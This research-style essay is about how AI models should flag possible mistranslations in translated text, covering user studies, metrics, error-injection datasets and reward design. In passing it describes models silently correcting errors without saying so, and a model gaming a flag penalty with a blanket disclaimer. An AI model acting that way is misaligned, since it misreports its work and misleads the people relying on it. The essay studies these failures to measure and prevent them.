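- **The missing person.** Asking is the standard remedy for an unclear or expensive step, but the model that processes 10,000 reports overnight can't ask anyone. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. A summary with a wrong name in it may have no visible side effect until somebody acts on it.

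Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. The documents are evidence of the developers' aims, and current models may be some way from meeting them.

### Why models seldom ask or decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) suggests that models often answer when they should ask or abstain. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable because they lacked information or contained a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

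Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers score their models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never loses points. The paper proposes announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q then expects to score

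q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain. A developer could set a high threshold for translated doses and a low one for restaurant reviews.

Asking a useful question is a separate skill. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models reasoning problems that each lacked one fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school-style arithmetic but were right only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often failed to choose the right question even for problems they could solve once they had the fact. In the tenant's case, asking whether the German has *müssen nicht* or *dürfen nicht*, which does mean "must not", would settle the matter in one reply, while "Could you clarify the letter?"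 is nearly useless.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) found a similar gap in programming tasks. Agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but when they asked about incomplete instructions, the users' answers considerably improved the agents' work. This agrees with the recommendation tests, in which models explained problems well once they noticed them.

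None of this work involved translated text. A mistranslation is probably harder to handle than a missing fact, because the model has a complete, fluent sentence that appears to answer the question. The results suggest that giving the model a general instruction to ask when unsure won't be enough, since it often doesn't recognise that it should be unsure.

### Should models flag less?

The main argument for flagging errors is that the model may be the last reader that can detect them before its own clean prose hides them. There are also three serious arguments for restraint.

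**Alarm fatigue** sets in when people see so many warnings that they stop reading them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that doctors overrode 49 to 96% of the alerts from their prescribing software. If readers of translated text behave the same way, each unnecessary flag makes later ones less effective. Suppose flags used to avert 60% of the harm from an error and now avert 10%. For an error with a probability of 5% and a harm of 100, a flag then reduces expected harm by 0.5 instead of 3, and is no longer worth raising.

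The risk that readers will tire of warnings is a strong reason not to flag the dish in the restaurant review, but a weak one for leaving the dose unflagged, since that flag would still be worth 5 even to readers who ignore most warnings. If a model rarely flags minor errors, readers are more likely to heed its warnings about serious ones. When a whole document is badly translated, one warning at the top tires readers less than thirty in the text.

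People often use machine translation when they can't wait for a translator, and a model that asks about every doubtful word makes it slower. A note or a second reading causes no delay, and a look-up takes seconds. Asking and holding back do make people wait, so a model can reserve them for steps that are hard to undo. Delay matters most in emergencies, where the model should give its best reading first and raise any doubts without stopping.

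The hardest objection to answer is that flagging errors may cast **suspicion on speakers of less-resourced languages**. Translation is worst for languages with little training text, so even a model that flags errors accurately will flag statements from Somali or Dinka speakers far more often than those from Spanish speakers. It will also raise more false alarms if it mistakes unfamiliar names and customs for errors. An official who sees warnings on every Somali statement may come to regard Somali applicants as unreliable.

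The rule above doesn't capture this problem, because it adds up harms and benefits without accounting for who they affect. A flag on an asylum statement might prevent the caseworker from making a wrong decision but make the applicant wait three months for an interpreter. The total benefit can outweigh the total harm even when the flag leaves the applicant worse off.

Staying silent could also harm these applicants. If the translation software changes a date, two statements by the same person will contradict each other, and without a flag the caseworker may conclude that the applicant is lying. The model should therefore flag particular words as possible software errors and never cast doubt on the speaker. The agency can then decide whether to pay for the interpreter, prioritize these cases, and refuse to count a contradiction against anyone until somebody has checked it against the original.

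## Wording a warning that the reader can use

A flag should cover five things. For the landlord's letter that reads "You must not repair the boiler", they are:

1. *The exact words in doubt.* Quoting "must not repair" lets the tenant find the sentence.
2. *The reason.* The translator may have misread *müssen nicht*.
3. *The likely intended reading, and how likely it is.* The landlord may have meant that the repair is optional. With only the English, the model can't put it more strongly than "may".
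4. *What in the answer depends on it.* The tenant needs to know before calling a plumber. The date on which the rent is due doesn't change.
5. *How to settle it.* The tenant can look for *müssen* or *dürfen* in the German letter.

All five fit into two or three sentences. An obvious slip needs less, such as "a storm surge (the translation has 'cyclonic dizziness')".

A blanket notice covers none of the five. NHK's subtitles carried two such notices, "This is an automatic translation" and "The translation may not be complete", according to AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). Neither alerted viewers to the error in the name of the disputed islands, and NHK found similar mistakes from the preceding days. Such a notice is still a useful cue for a model that reads the text.

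### Three flags, with a bad version of each

These examples are invented, but the ambiguities in them are real.

Before an operation, a nurse asks a model to summarise a patient's notes, which were translated from Spanish. The medical history, which contains an acronym, reads "high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, PCR test in 2021".

> "PCR test in 2021" probably means a cardiac arrest. Spanish doctors also use PCR for *parada cardiorrespiratoria* (cardiac arrest), and everything else in this list is an illness. This could affect the anaesthetic, so I recommend checking with the patient or the clinic that wrote the notes.

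*Bad version:* "The patient had a cardiac arrest in 2021."

This is a silent correction. If the guess is wrong, the patient's file now records a cardiac arrest that never happened. Even if the guess is right, a colleague who compares the summary with the translation will find only a laboratory test and may delete the cardiac arrest as a mistake.

**A person's name.** An auditor gives a model translated minutes from a Japanese company and asks who approved a payment. Yuko Tanaka requested the payment and Hiroko Tanaka approved it.

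> "Yuko Tanaka" and "Hiroko Tanaka" may be the same person, because the given name 裕子 can be read either way. If so, she approved her own request. You can check whether the two names use the same characters in the Japanese minutes. If they do, the company would still need to confirm that they are one person, since two people can share a name.

*Bad version:* "Hiroko Tanaka, whose name the software mistranslated as Yuko, approved her own payment."

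This version is overconfident. Tanaka is a common surname, so the company could easily employ two women with that name. Even if there is only one, nothing in the English shows which reading of her name is right. The auditor could accuse someone of misconduct because of a guess about spelling.

**A possible lost negation.** A lawyer asks for a summary of a witness statement translated from Turkish.

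> The translation reads "I saw who was driving. That is why I could not give the police a name." These sentences don't fit together. A "not" may be missing from the first, since Turkish *gördüm* ("I saw") and *görmedim* ("I did not see") look alike. One may have been wrongly added to the second, or the witness may have seen the driver but not known them. The rest of the statement doesn't settle it, so this summary leaves open whether the witness saw the driver. A Turkish speaker should check both sentences.

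*Bad version:* "Parts of this statement are unclear, possibly because of the translation."

The lawyer can't tell from this vague warning which sentences to have checked, and it makes the whole witness statement sound unreliable. The good version states the specific problem without offering a correction. Choosing the most natural-sounding reading would amount to inventing testimony about who was driving.

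### How people use translation warnings

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of help on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from emergency department instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 30 saw a label based on a quality estimation score, such as one indicating that the translation kept most of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation.

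The researchers scored each physician's decisions by correctness and confidence:

score = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × cᵢ / 5,

where sᵢ is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and cᵢ is the physician's confidence from 1 to 5. A confident mistake therefore costs more than a hesitant one. The labels raised the average score by about three-quarters, while back-translation made no significant difference.

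Back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors, though. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", 91% of physicians with a back-translation made the right decision, compared with 37% of those with a label. For a mistranslation of an epilepsy patient's diagnosis and medicines that could have been life-threatening, the figures were 97% and 80%. A serious weakness of the labels was that the software rated two of the nine translations that posed a moderate or greater risk as consistent with the source. Neither method helped much with a sentence about avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin, which 31% of physicians with a back-translation and 23% of those with a label judged correctly.

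The physicians nevertheless had more confidence in the labels (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6). They most wanted a yes-or-no verdict, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories relevant to medicine.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of feedback with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each person judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour, first unaided and then with one kind of feedback. Half the translations were safe, and the other half contained planted errors.

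| Feedback | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 3.89 |
| Short explanation from a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.11 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.06 |
| Table of questions, answered from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.22 |

The explanations, back-translations and question table all significantly improved people's decisions. The highlights did not. They marked Spanish words, which the participants couldn't read. People rated the explanations as helpful as the back-translations, but they abandoned a right decision nearly twice as often after seeing the explanations. The question table showed people which fact had changed and let them judge for themselves whether it mattered.

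Participants in both experiments could read the source but not the translation, whereas someone who relies on a model that is given translated text is usually in the opposite position. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. They gave 45 people, whose French ranged from basic to fluent, English translations of 16 spoken French passages. Participants chose which sentences to have professionally retranslated so that a program could answer a question about the passage, and they lost points for each request.

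Highlighting suspected errors in the English led to the most correct answers, 70.0% compared with 64.6% without help. It also led to the lowest average score, 38.5 points compared with 46.9, because people often sent off whatever was highlighted. A transcript of the French led to the best average score, 49.8. These differences are uncertain because each condition had only 15 people. Fluent French speakers scored best with no help. The highlighting software also had correct English transcripts, which a model reading a translation would not have.

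Better highlights may not solve the problem. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 professional editors of machine translations and found only modest differences between highlights made by people and those made by software. How much the highlights helped depended heavily on the subject, the language and the editor's speed.

A highlight gives readers a reason to check a phrase but no way to judge whether checking is worth the effort. The model should therefore also explain what would change if the phrase were mistranslated. It can use the format of the question table: "What happened in 2021? The translation has 'a laboratory test', but 'a cardiac arrest' is more likely."

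*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides the best evidence for general warnings. In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. Of three interventions, only a standing disclaimer helped people distinguish good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect. But people can check an argument by rereading a logic question, while a reader who knows no Turkish can't check a Turkish statement by rereading it. A flag should therefore include a way to settle the doubt, which the museum visitors studied by Xiao and colleagues lacked.

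A smaller survey, Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026), found little effect from disclaimers. It asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice, and the position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. But they reported nearly as much influence when there was no disclaimer (3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version), so the measure is doubtful.

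None of these experiments tested a flag with all five parts. The evidence supports showing people how the meaning changed, but the full list of parts is partly a matter of judgement.

### Keeping the doubt attached

The nurse's summary might go to another model, which writes a briefing for the surgical team. "Probably a cardiac arrest" can then become "cardiac arrest in 2021". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested tended to make claims sound more certain when rewriting them. One radiology report listed a lung disease among the possible explanations for a finding, and the small model Qwen3-8B rewrote the report to present that disease as the cause. With medical texts, the effect could build up over repeated rewriting.

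In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it "confidence laundering" when one step makes a doubtful decision and passes on only a clean result, which the next step trusts too much. Adding a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. They argue that a single confidence score isn't enough, because the next step can't tell from it what is doubtful or what to do. They prefer to pass on part of the model's internal state, which could preserve more information than words, but the nurse couldn't read it.

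Errors also become harder to find as later steps build on them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers after the first step of a four-step chain that wrote financial reports. Without the source documents, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them in the first step's text but only 50.9% in the last step's. By the last step, a wrong cost could have become a percentage increase and then part of a story about supply problems.

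When a program checked the numbers at every handoff, 16.2% of the errors remained, compared with 58.4% when it checked only the final report. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of early checking, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. Even with early checks, the next model failed to use the correction for about a third of the errors caught, which left a gap in the report. A warning should therefore include the likely correct reading, if there is one.

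Structured data can help preserve both. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unsupported claims through five rounds of summarising by small open models. With plain text, 62.7% of claims kept their meaning when one model did every round, and 31.3% did when five different models took turns. When each claim was passed along with a record of its status, source, evidence and history, the figures were 97.0% and 95.7%.

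The claim had its own field in the record, so the models may have just copied it. No translation was involved. The models also damaged some records, and in the mixed chain Mistral 7B returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time. Ordinary program code, not the models, should therefore store the original record and attach it at each step.

For the patient's notes, a record might look like this:

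```json
{
  "id": "history-03",
  "translation": "PCR test in 2021",
  "source": "PCR en 2021",
  "reason": "PCR can also mean cardiac arrest in Spanish; the other items are illnesses",
  "likely_reading": "cardiac arrest in 2021",
  "confidence": "probable",
  "affects": "anaesthetic risk",
  "to_settle": "ask the patient or the clinic",
  "status": "open"
}
```

The abbreviation is ambiguous in the Spanish too, so the source doesn't settle the question. The record should still include the source words, so that a Spanish-speaking doctor can judge them without searching the file. Attaching the whole document would be less useful, because the readers Mao and colleagues studied often failed to notice lost content even with the source on the screen.

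Translation researchers already use similar records. The format in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) includes a quotation, a reason, a category and a field showing whether the marked words are in the source or the translation. With that last field, a record can mark an omission, such as the missing instruction to take rescue medicines, by quoting the source. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) adds a severity level and a suggested replacement. Its instructions are to give the most natural alternative even when there is no clear fix. That is reasonable for awkward style but dangerous for the Turkish witness statement, where the "likely_reading" field should stay empty.

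In a warning, a confidence score from the translation software is a poor substitute for the reason a passage may be wrong. W3C's *its20 CVS commit* (2012), which contains draft wording for a web standard, defines such a score as the translation engine's self-reported confidence and warns against comparing scores from different engines, so a score of 0.8 from one service may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

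Long records add work for every later model that has to process them. *LProp* (2026) describes a trade-off between compact signals, which lose detail, and detailed descriptions, which make the input longer. A system can keep the full record in a database and pass on a short version, such as "probably cardiac arrest; unconfirmed; see history-03". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which concerns how doubts survive when a system compresses its memory, also favours explicit marking over longer wording.

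Before a summary is passed on, another model can compare it with the open records. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes suitable questions, such as whether a summary has dropped words like "may" or presented a tentative idea as established fact. If the surgical briefing states the cardiac arrest as certain while history-03 is still open, the program should send the briefing back for rewriting.

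A record's status should change only when somebody settles the question, for example when the clinic replies that the patient did have a cardiac arrest. A model should not be able to close the record just by restating the claim more firmly. Once the question is settled, the program can use the record's identifier to find and update every summary that relied on the doubtful words.

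## Testing and training the behaviour

To test whether a model flags mistranslations while doing other work, a developer should give it translated passages, some containing a critical error, and ask for a summary, an answer, a completed form or a reply to an email. The prompt shouldn't mention errors. The developer then records how the model handles each critical error.

### A test without a hint

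Suppose a Spanish clinic writes, "Tome un comprimido cada 12 horas. La consulta está en la segunda planta." In English this means "Take one tablet every 12 hours. The consulting room is on the second floor." The test gives a model an English version and a patient's question, "How often do I take the tablets?" It needs four kinds of passage:

- *A correct translation.* The model should answer "every 12 hours" without a warning.
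- *An error that changes the answer.* The English says "every 2 hours", and the model should flag it.
- *An error that doesn't affect the task.* The English says "second plant", because *planta* means both "floor" and "plant". The best reply answers the question about the tablets and ignores the plant.
- *A correct translation of a surprising true event.* This needs a different text, such as an accurate report that a chatbot's mistake nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship.

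A test needs to include harmless errors and surprising but true events, because otherwise a model could get full marks by flagging every error and everything strange. Famous events, such as Australian soldiers using machine guns against emus in 1932, are too easy because most models already know about them. Recent or local news works better, provided someone has confirmed that the event happened and that the translation is accurate.

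Each corrupted passage should have a correct version that the model reads in a separate conversation. If a model flags 60% of the corrupted passages and 20% of the correct ones, the errors account for only about 40 of the 60 percentage points. The developer can also repeat the test with the English alone, with the English labelled as a machine translation, and with the Spanish beside it. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled versions would show whether a label alone makes the model more careful.

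### Scoring four abilities

A single score would hide the reason a model fails, so the test should measure four abilities separately.

| Ability | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | How often the reply doubts the translation when there is an error |
| Locating | How many of those flags quote the wrong words |
| Judging relevance | Whether the model flags errors that change the answer and leaves harmless ones alone |
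| Wording | Whether the flag gives a reason, a likely reading, the effect on the answer and a way to check |

Suppose a model notices 60% of the errors that matter, quotes the right words for 90% of those, correctly explains the effect on the answer for 80% of that group, and words 70% of the remaining flags well. It handles 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 30%, of the errors properly. Perfect wording would raise this to 43%, while perfect noticing would raise it to 50%, so the developer should work on noticing first.

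If the model doesn't mention the "second plant" in its reply, it may have missed the error or judged it irrelevant. The tester can then ask whether any of the text looks mistranslated. The answer shows whether the model can find the error when asked, but not whether it had already noticed it.

Testers should count silent repairs separately, and a program can do much of the counting if the tester knows which words changed. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in translated farm machinery manuals and had a model translate the manuals back into English. An error was "carried" if the wrong value appeared in the English, "hidden" if the original value had returned, and "garbled" if neither appeared. For the clinic's letter, "every 2 hours" with no comment would mean that the model adopted the error, and "every 12 hours" with no comment would be a silent repair.

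These simple rules agreed with Oksanen's reading in 85% of 117 cases. Clef, a language model used as a judge, agreed in only 66%. It treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent, and it often overlooked missing conditions. A tester who uses a model to score replies should therefore check a sample by hand.

### What a realistic error rate does to the score

Suppose a model reads 1,000 passages, 20 of which contain a critical error. It catches 80% of those errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 passages. That makes 16 justified flags and 49 false alarms, so its precision is 16/65, or about 25%.

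The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also counts the 4 missed errors and the 931 correct passages that the model left alone:

MCC = (16 × 931 − 49 × 4) / √(65 × 20 × 980 × 935) ≈ 0.43.

If half of the 1,000 passages had an error, the same detector would raise 400 correct flags and 25 false alarms. Its precision would be 94% and its MCC 0.76, even though the detector is no better.

The effect is easy to calculate for any error rate. Let π be the share of passages with an error, r the recall, f the false-alarm rate, and q = πr + (1 − π)f the share of passages that the detector flags. Then

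precision = πr / q

MCC = (r − f) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))].

Chopra and colleagues report that, in their test sets from the WMT competitions, 30% of the 2021 passages and 5.5% of the 2022 passages had a critical error. The table applies the same 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate throughout.

| Passages with a critical error | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.76 |
| 30% (WMT 2021) | 87% | 0.77 |
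| 5.5% (WMT 2022) | 48% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 25% | 0.43 |

When errors are rare, a detector that flags almost nothing can still score very high on some metrics. LFM2-350M, a very small model, almost always answered that the 2022 passages had no error. Its F1 score was 0.96 for correct translations and 0.02 for errors, and its MCC was about 0.

A test with a realistic error rate needs many passages to include enough errors to measure recall. If the model catches 16 of only 20 errors, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. It takes less work to measure recall on several hundred corrupted passages and the false-alarm rate on several thousand correct ones, then calculate precision for the error rate expected in use. Each passage should start a new conversation, or earlier passages may lead the model to expect frequent errors.

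### Where test passages can come from

Researchers have built several collections of translations with known errors to test software that only judges translations. A developer could reuse these passages for language models by adding an ordinary task to each.

Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, describe SMAUG, a program that plants critical errors. To replace a name, it works in three steps:

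1. Software finds the names in a sentence and picks one at random.
2. The program hides that name and mT5, a multilingual language model, fills the gap. "John saw a movie with Bob" might become "Mike saw a movie with Bob".
3. Filters discard the result if the number of names has changed or, optionally, if the new sentence is too close to the old one.

The suggested minimum difference is five characters. This removes trivial spelling variants, but it would also remove a real error like Sim-yeol becoming Chim-yeol, which takes only two changes. SMAUG replaces numbers in a similar way, and it also negates verbs, inserts invented material and deletes phrases between punctuation marks. For their own test set, the researchers checked the results by hand and kept about 50 examples for each error type and language pair.

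*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) is larger, with about 31,000 examples from ten languages into English. The team took translations by Google, corrected any critical errors, and then made exactly one change to each. Of their 35 types of change, ten count as critical. In one example, the presenter who interviews Greta Thunberg changes from Stephen Colbert to John Oliver, and nothing in the text shows that the name is wrong. In another, "the pain" that a man cannot relieve with medication becomes "the pleasure", which almost any reader would notice. The minor changes, such as a missing full stop, can serve as examples of errors that a model should ignore.

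ACES (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a collection of test sets covering 68 kinds of translation error, from altered characters to mistakes that only knowledge of the world can reveal. The researchers made some of the sets automatically and others by hand (*ACES*, 2023). Each example pairs a good translation with a bad one, and a checker passes if it rates the good one higher. A model summarising a translated news feed sees only one version, so a test of flagging should also show it only one.

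Span-ACES adds the location of each planted error. Thellmann and colleagues point out that it marks no other errors, so a checker loses points for finding another genuine error in the same sentence. They moved the planted errors into human translations, which should contain fewer other errors, and discarded unclear cases, leaving 1,407 examples.

The newest of these collections is SynCED-EnDe, for English-to-German translation. To build it, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (*SynCED-EnDe 2025*, 2025) used DeepL to translate recent sentences from British government guidance and question-and-answer websites, then had GPT-4o add one error to half of the translations. The test set has 100 errors of each of five types: names, numbers, negation or sentiment, safety information, and insults that the source doesn't contain. People checked the 1,000 test pairs, but only language models checked the 8,000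 training pairs.

SynCED also gives each error an "intricacy" score, meant to measure how hard the error is to detect. One part of the score is 0.35 × (6 − O), where O runs from 1 for a very obvious error to 5 for an extremely subtle one. As published, this part is backwards, because it gives 1.75 points to the most obvious errors and 0.35 to the subtlest. A tester who wants difficult examples should select those with a high O instead.

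### Why planted errors can mislead

GPT-4o was nearly perfect on SynCED but poor on the natural errors from 2021. The SynCED paper attributes a similar gap for XLM-R, an older encoder, partly to balanced labels. Balanced training data may have helped XLM-R, but the proportion of errors in the test can't explain much of the gap, because a detector with fixed recall and false-alarm rates scores almost the same whether that proportion is 50% or 30%.

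The main reason is most likely that the planted errors are more obvious. GPT-4o might also recognise the kind of error it tends to plant, but this can't be the main reason, because Chopra and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, from another company, scored 0.96 on SynCED.

Planted errors are often less believable than a translator's because the program that makes them doesn't take the text's subject into account. Removing a negation in one of Oksanen's manuals produced the statement that "the maximum permitted speed of 540 rpm may be exceeded", which contradicts itself. A translator's errors usually come from a misreading that makes some sense in context.

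In one respect, planted errors can be harder to detect than real ones. The word *planta* explains the mistranslation "second plant", but no source word explains a randomly substituted name. A model that looks for such a cause before flagging an error would be cautious about planted names, and would score lower on the test even though its reasoning was sound.

Natural errors avoid these problems, but Alves and colleagues note that they are uncommon, so finding enough of them in real translations can take a lot of human work. A compromise is to have translation systems produce the errors and to automate the labelling. *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) compares machine translations with human ones to find the words that differ. A model other than the one that produced the translation then gives each word a probability, which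 indicates how serious the error is. A correct word can still be labelled as an error if the human translator chose a different one.

A good test would report results for natural and planted errors separately. It would use the planted errors mainly to compare error types, since it is easy to plant equal numbers of each type.

### When annotators disagree

In 2021, WMT had professional translators decide which natural errors were critical, using definitions that Specia reproduces in *Critical error categories and examples*. Three translators labelled each passage, and the majority label was kept. A passage that two translators called dangerous and one called harmless therefore has the same label as a passage that all three called dangerous.

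Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose annotators miss 4 of the 20 critical errors in 1,000 passages and wrongly mark 10 harmless passages as critical. A detector that flags exactly the 20 real errors would then get 16 hits, 4 apparent false alarms and 10 apparent misses. Its Matthews correlation coefficient would be 0.69 instead of 1. Separately scoring the passages on which all annotators agreed would show how much of a poor result comes from disputed cases.

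Disagreement about where an error begins and ends also lowers scores. Thellmann and colleagues measured how well Mistral-Large located accuracy errors in their cleaned version of Span-ACES. The model's F1 was 0.34 when it had to mark exactly the right words and 0.60 when it could include up to three extra tokens on either side. The looser measure is fairer for a flag in a summary, because a reader can find the error as easily from "every 2 hours" as from "2".

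### Training a checker on planted errors

Oksanen's October 2026 study illustrates what a model can and can't learn from planted errors. EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model for European languages, learned to compare English passages with their translations and answer either "Same meaning" or "Check", with an explanation. The training material came from ten manuals by one manufacturer, in 24 languages besides English. It contained 9,032 passages with a planted error and 8,263 correct ones. The test used two other manuals, with 5,332 planted errors.

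| | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 26% | 85% |
| Changed unit | 15% | 62% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 17% | 93% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 20% | 96% |
| Missing negation | 28% | 98% |
| Missing condition | 3% | 97% |
| All planted errors | 19% | 91% |
| Unchanged translations | 19% | 3% |
| Harmless edits, such as a decimal comma | 32% | 13% |

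The test errors came from a different language model than the training errors, so the checker didn't just learn to recognise one model's errors. It was worse at catching changes to numbers and units that it hadn't seen in training. In training, wrong numbers were doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5. In the test, it caught 86 to 95% of numbers that were ten times too large, but only 4 to 55% of those that were ten times too small, depending on the training run. It missed every case where "Nm", the unit for how hard to tighten a bolt, became "N". A simple program that compared figures and units caught all of these errors, but it also flagged 38% of the harmless edits.

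The results on real text were much worse. The checker flagged 20 of 500 unchanged Finnish passages, but Oksanen read them and found a real difference in only one. In ten cases, the checker had treated *tulee*, a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, as "should". In nine others, it reported a missing negation where the Finnish had the same meaning without one. So 95% of its flags were wrong, despite the 91% detection rate on planted errors. The passages came from published manuals, which probably contain few errors.

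Oksanen trained another copy of the model to translate the manuals back into English, with the published English text as the right answer. This taught it to repair errors silently. Before training, its English preserved 94% of the weakened obligations, and afterwards only 30%. For example, the trained model wrote that used oil "must" be collected where the Estonian passage had "should". Its average score on COMET, the usual measure of translation quality, rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so the score did not reveal the problem.

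The same thing could happen to a model that summarises translated text. If developers train it on faulty translations but use summaries of the originals as the right answers, it learns to guess the original meaning and never to mention that the translation differs.

Adding natural errors to the training data doesn't guarantee better results on them. Chopra and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a mixture of natural and planted errors. Its MCC rose from 0.67 to 0.95 on SynCED, but only from 0.25 to 0.36 on the 2021 errors. GPT-4o-mini gained more from the same data, so the results also depend on the model.

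Inconsistent human labels may be part of the difficulty. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a translation model from Cohere, reports that training on human labels alone barely improved error detection. The developers instead had a strong model mark real translation errors. This makes the labels more consistent, but the trained model will copy the strong model's mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning for error detection

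In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each, instead of copying a correct answer. Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, trained small models this way to score English-to-Malayalam translations. Three annotators had scored each translation from 0 to 100 and added short remarks, such as a note that it omitted "to travel AC and first class". Their scores agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.95, perhaps because a native speaker gave weekly feedback on a sample.

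For each translation, the model writes four answers, each with a score, the types of error and an explanation. In the most successful version, the reward for an answer is

R = 0.30 × A + 0.30 × B + 0.25 × E + 0.15 × F.

In the reward, A is 1 − |predicted score − human score| / 100. B depends on whether the predicted score falls in the right range, for example 71 to 90. E is the number of error types that appear in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either. F depends on whether the answer follows the required format. Training makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the four answers, and less likely if it is below.

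The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.571 with human scores. The reward for error types helped only a little, since the best result without it was 0.550. Adding rewards for the wording and length of the explanation lowered the correlation to 0.543.

The annotators' remarks contributed far more than the reward did. The prompt for these results included the remarks, which described the errors people had found. A model reading a translated news report has no such remarks to show it what the translator left out. Without them, the same method reached only 0.241, below ordinary fine-tuning (0.277) and well below COMETKiwi (0.474). With them, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without this training, reached 0.562.

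In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model on human preferences between pairs of translations, without error labels. The model writes an analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness before giving its judgement. Preferences are easier to collect than marked errors, but the preferred translation can still contain a critical error.

In all of these studies, the model's only task was to judge the translation, so none of them shows that a model trained this way would flag an error while writing a summary. Thellmann and colleagues did study models doing another task, answering exam questions, but they measured lost accuracy and did not train any models.

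Training on realistic planted errors doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on planted reasoning errors failed to make them correct their own, even though the planted errors covered nearly all the kinds of mistake the models made. This result may not carry over to mistranslations, because they come from another system.

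### A reward for flagging during another task

For a model that summarises or answers questions, the reward has to cover the task as well as the flags. One possible form is

R = Q − m × M − s × S − f × F.

Q is the quality of the reply, from 0 to 1. M is 1 if the reply repeats a critical error that matters to the task without flagging it. S is 1 if the reply corrects the error without saying so. F is the number of unnecessary flags, and m, s and f are the corresponding penalties. This sketch is untested, but simple arithmetic shows what a model would learn from different penalties.

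The table compares the 80% detector from earlier with a model that never flags and one that flags every passage. Each figure is the total penalty over 1,000 passages, with f set to 1. The figures exclude silent repairs and differences in Q.

| Passages with an error | Penalty for a miss (m) | Never flags | Detector | Always flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | **20** | 53 | 980 |
| 2% | 10 | 200 | **89** | 980 |
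| 2% | 500 | 10,000 | 2,049 | **980** |
| 50% | 10 | 5,000 | 1,025 | **500** |

Suppose the penalty for missing an error is m times the penalty for a false alarm. Errors are rare, so if m is 1 or less, the model scores best by flagging nothing. If m is 500, it scores best by flagging everything. At an error rate of 2%, the detector scores better than either strategy when m is between about 3 and 233. But if a developer keeps m at 10 and trains on a set where half the passages are wrong, flagging everything scores best again. The developer should therefore choose penalties that suit the error rate in the training data, then test the model at the error rate expected in use.

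A model can also hedge by ending every reply with "parts of this text may be mistranslated". If that sentence counts as a flag, the model avoids every penalty for a miss without finding any errors. A flag should therefore count only if it quotes the wrong words, and the general notice should count as an unnecessary flag. Each additional phrase the model flags should carry its own penalty, or the model could quote the whole document.

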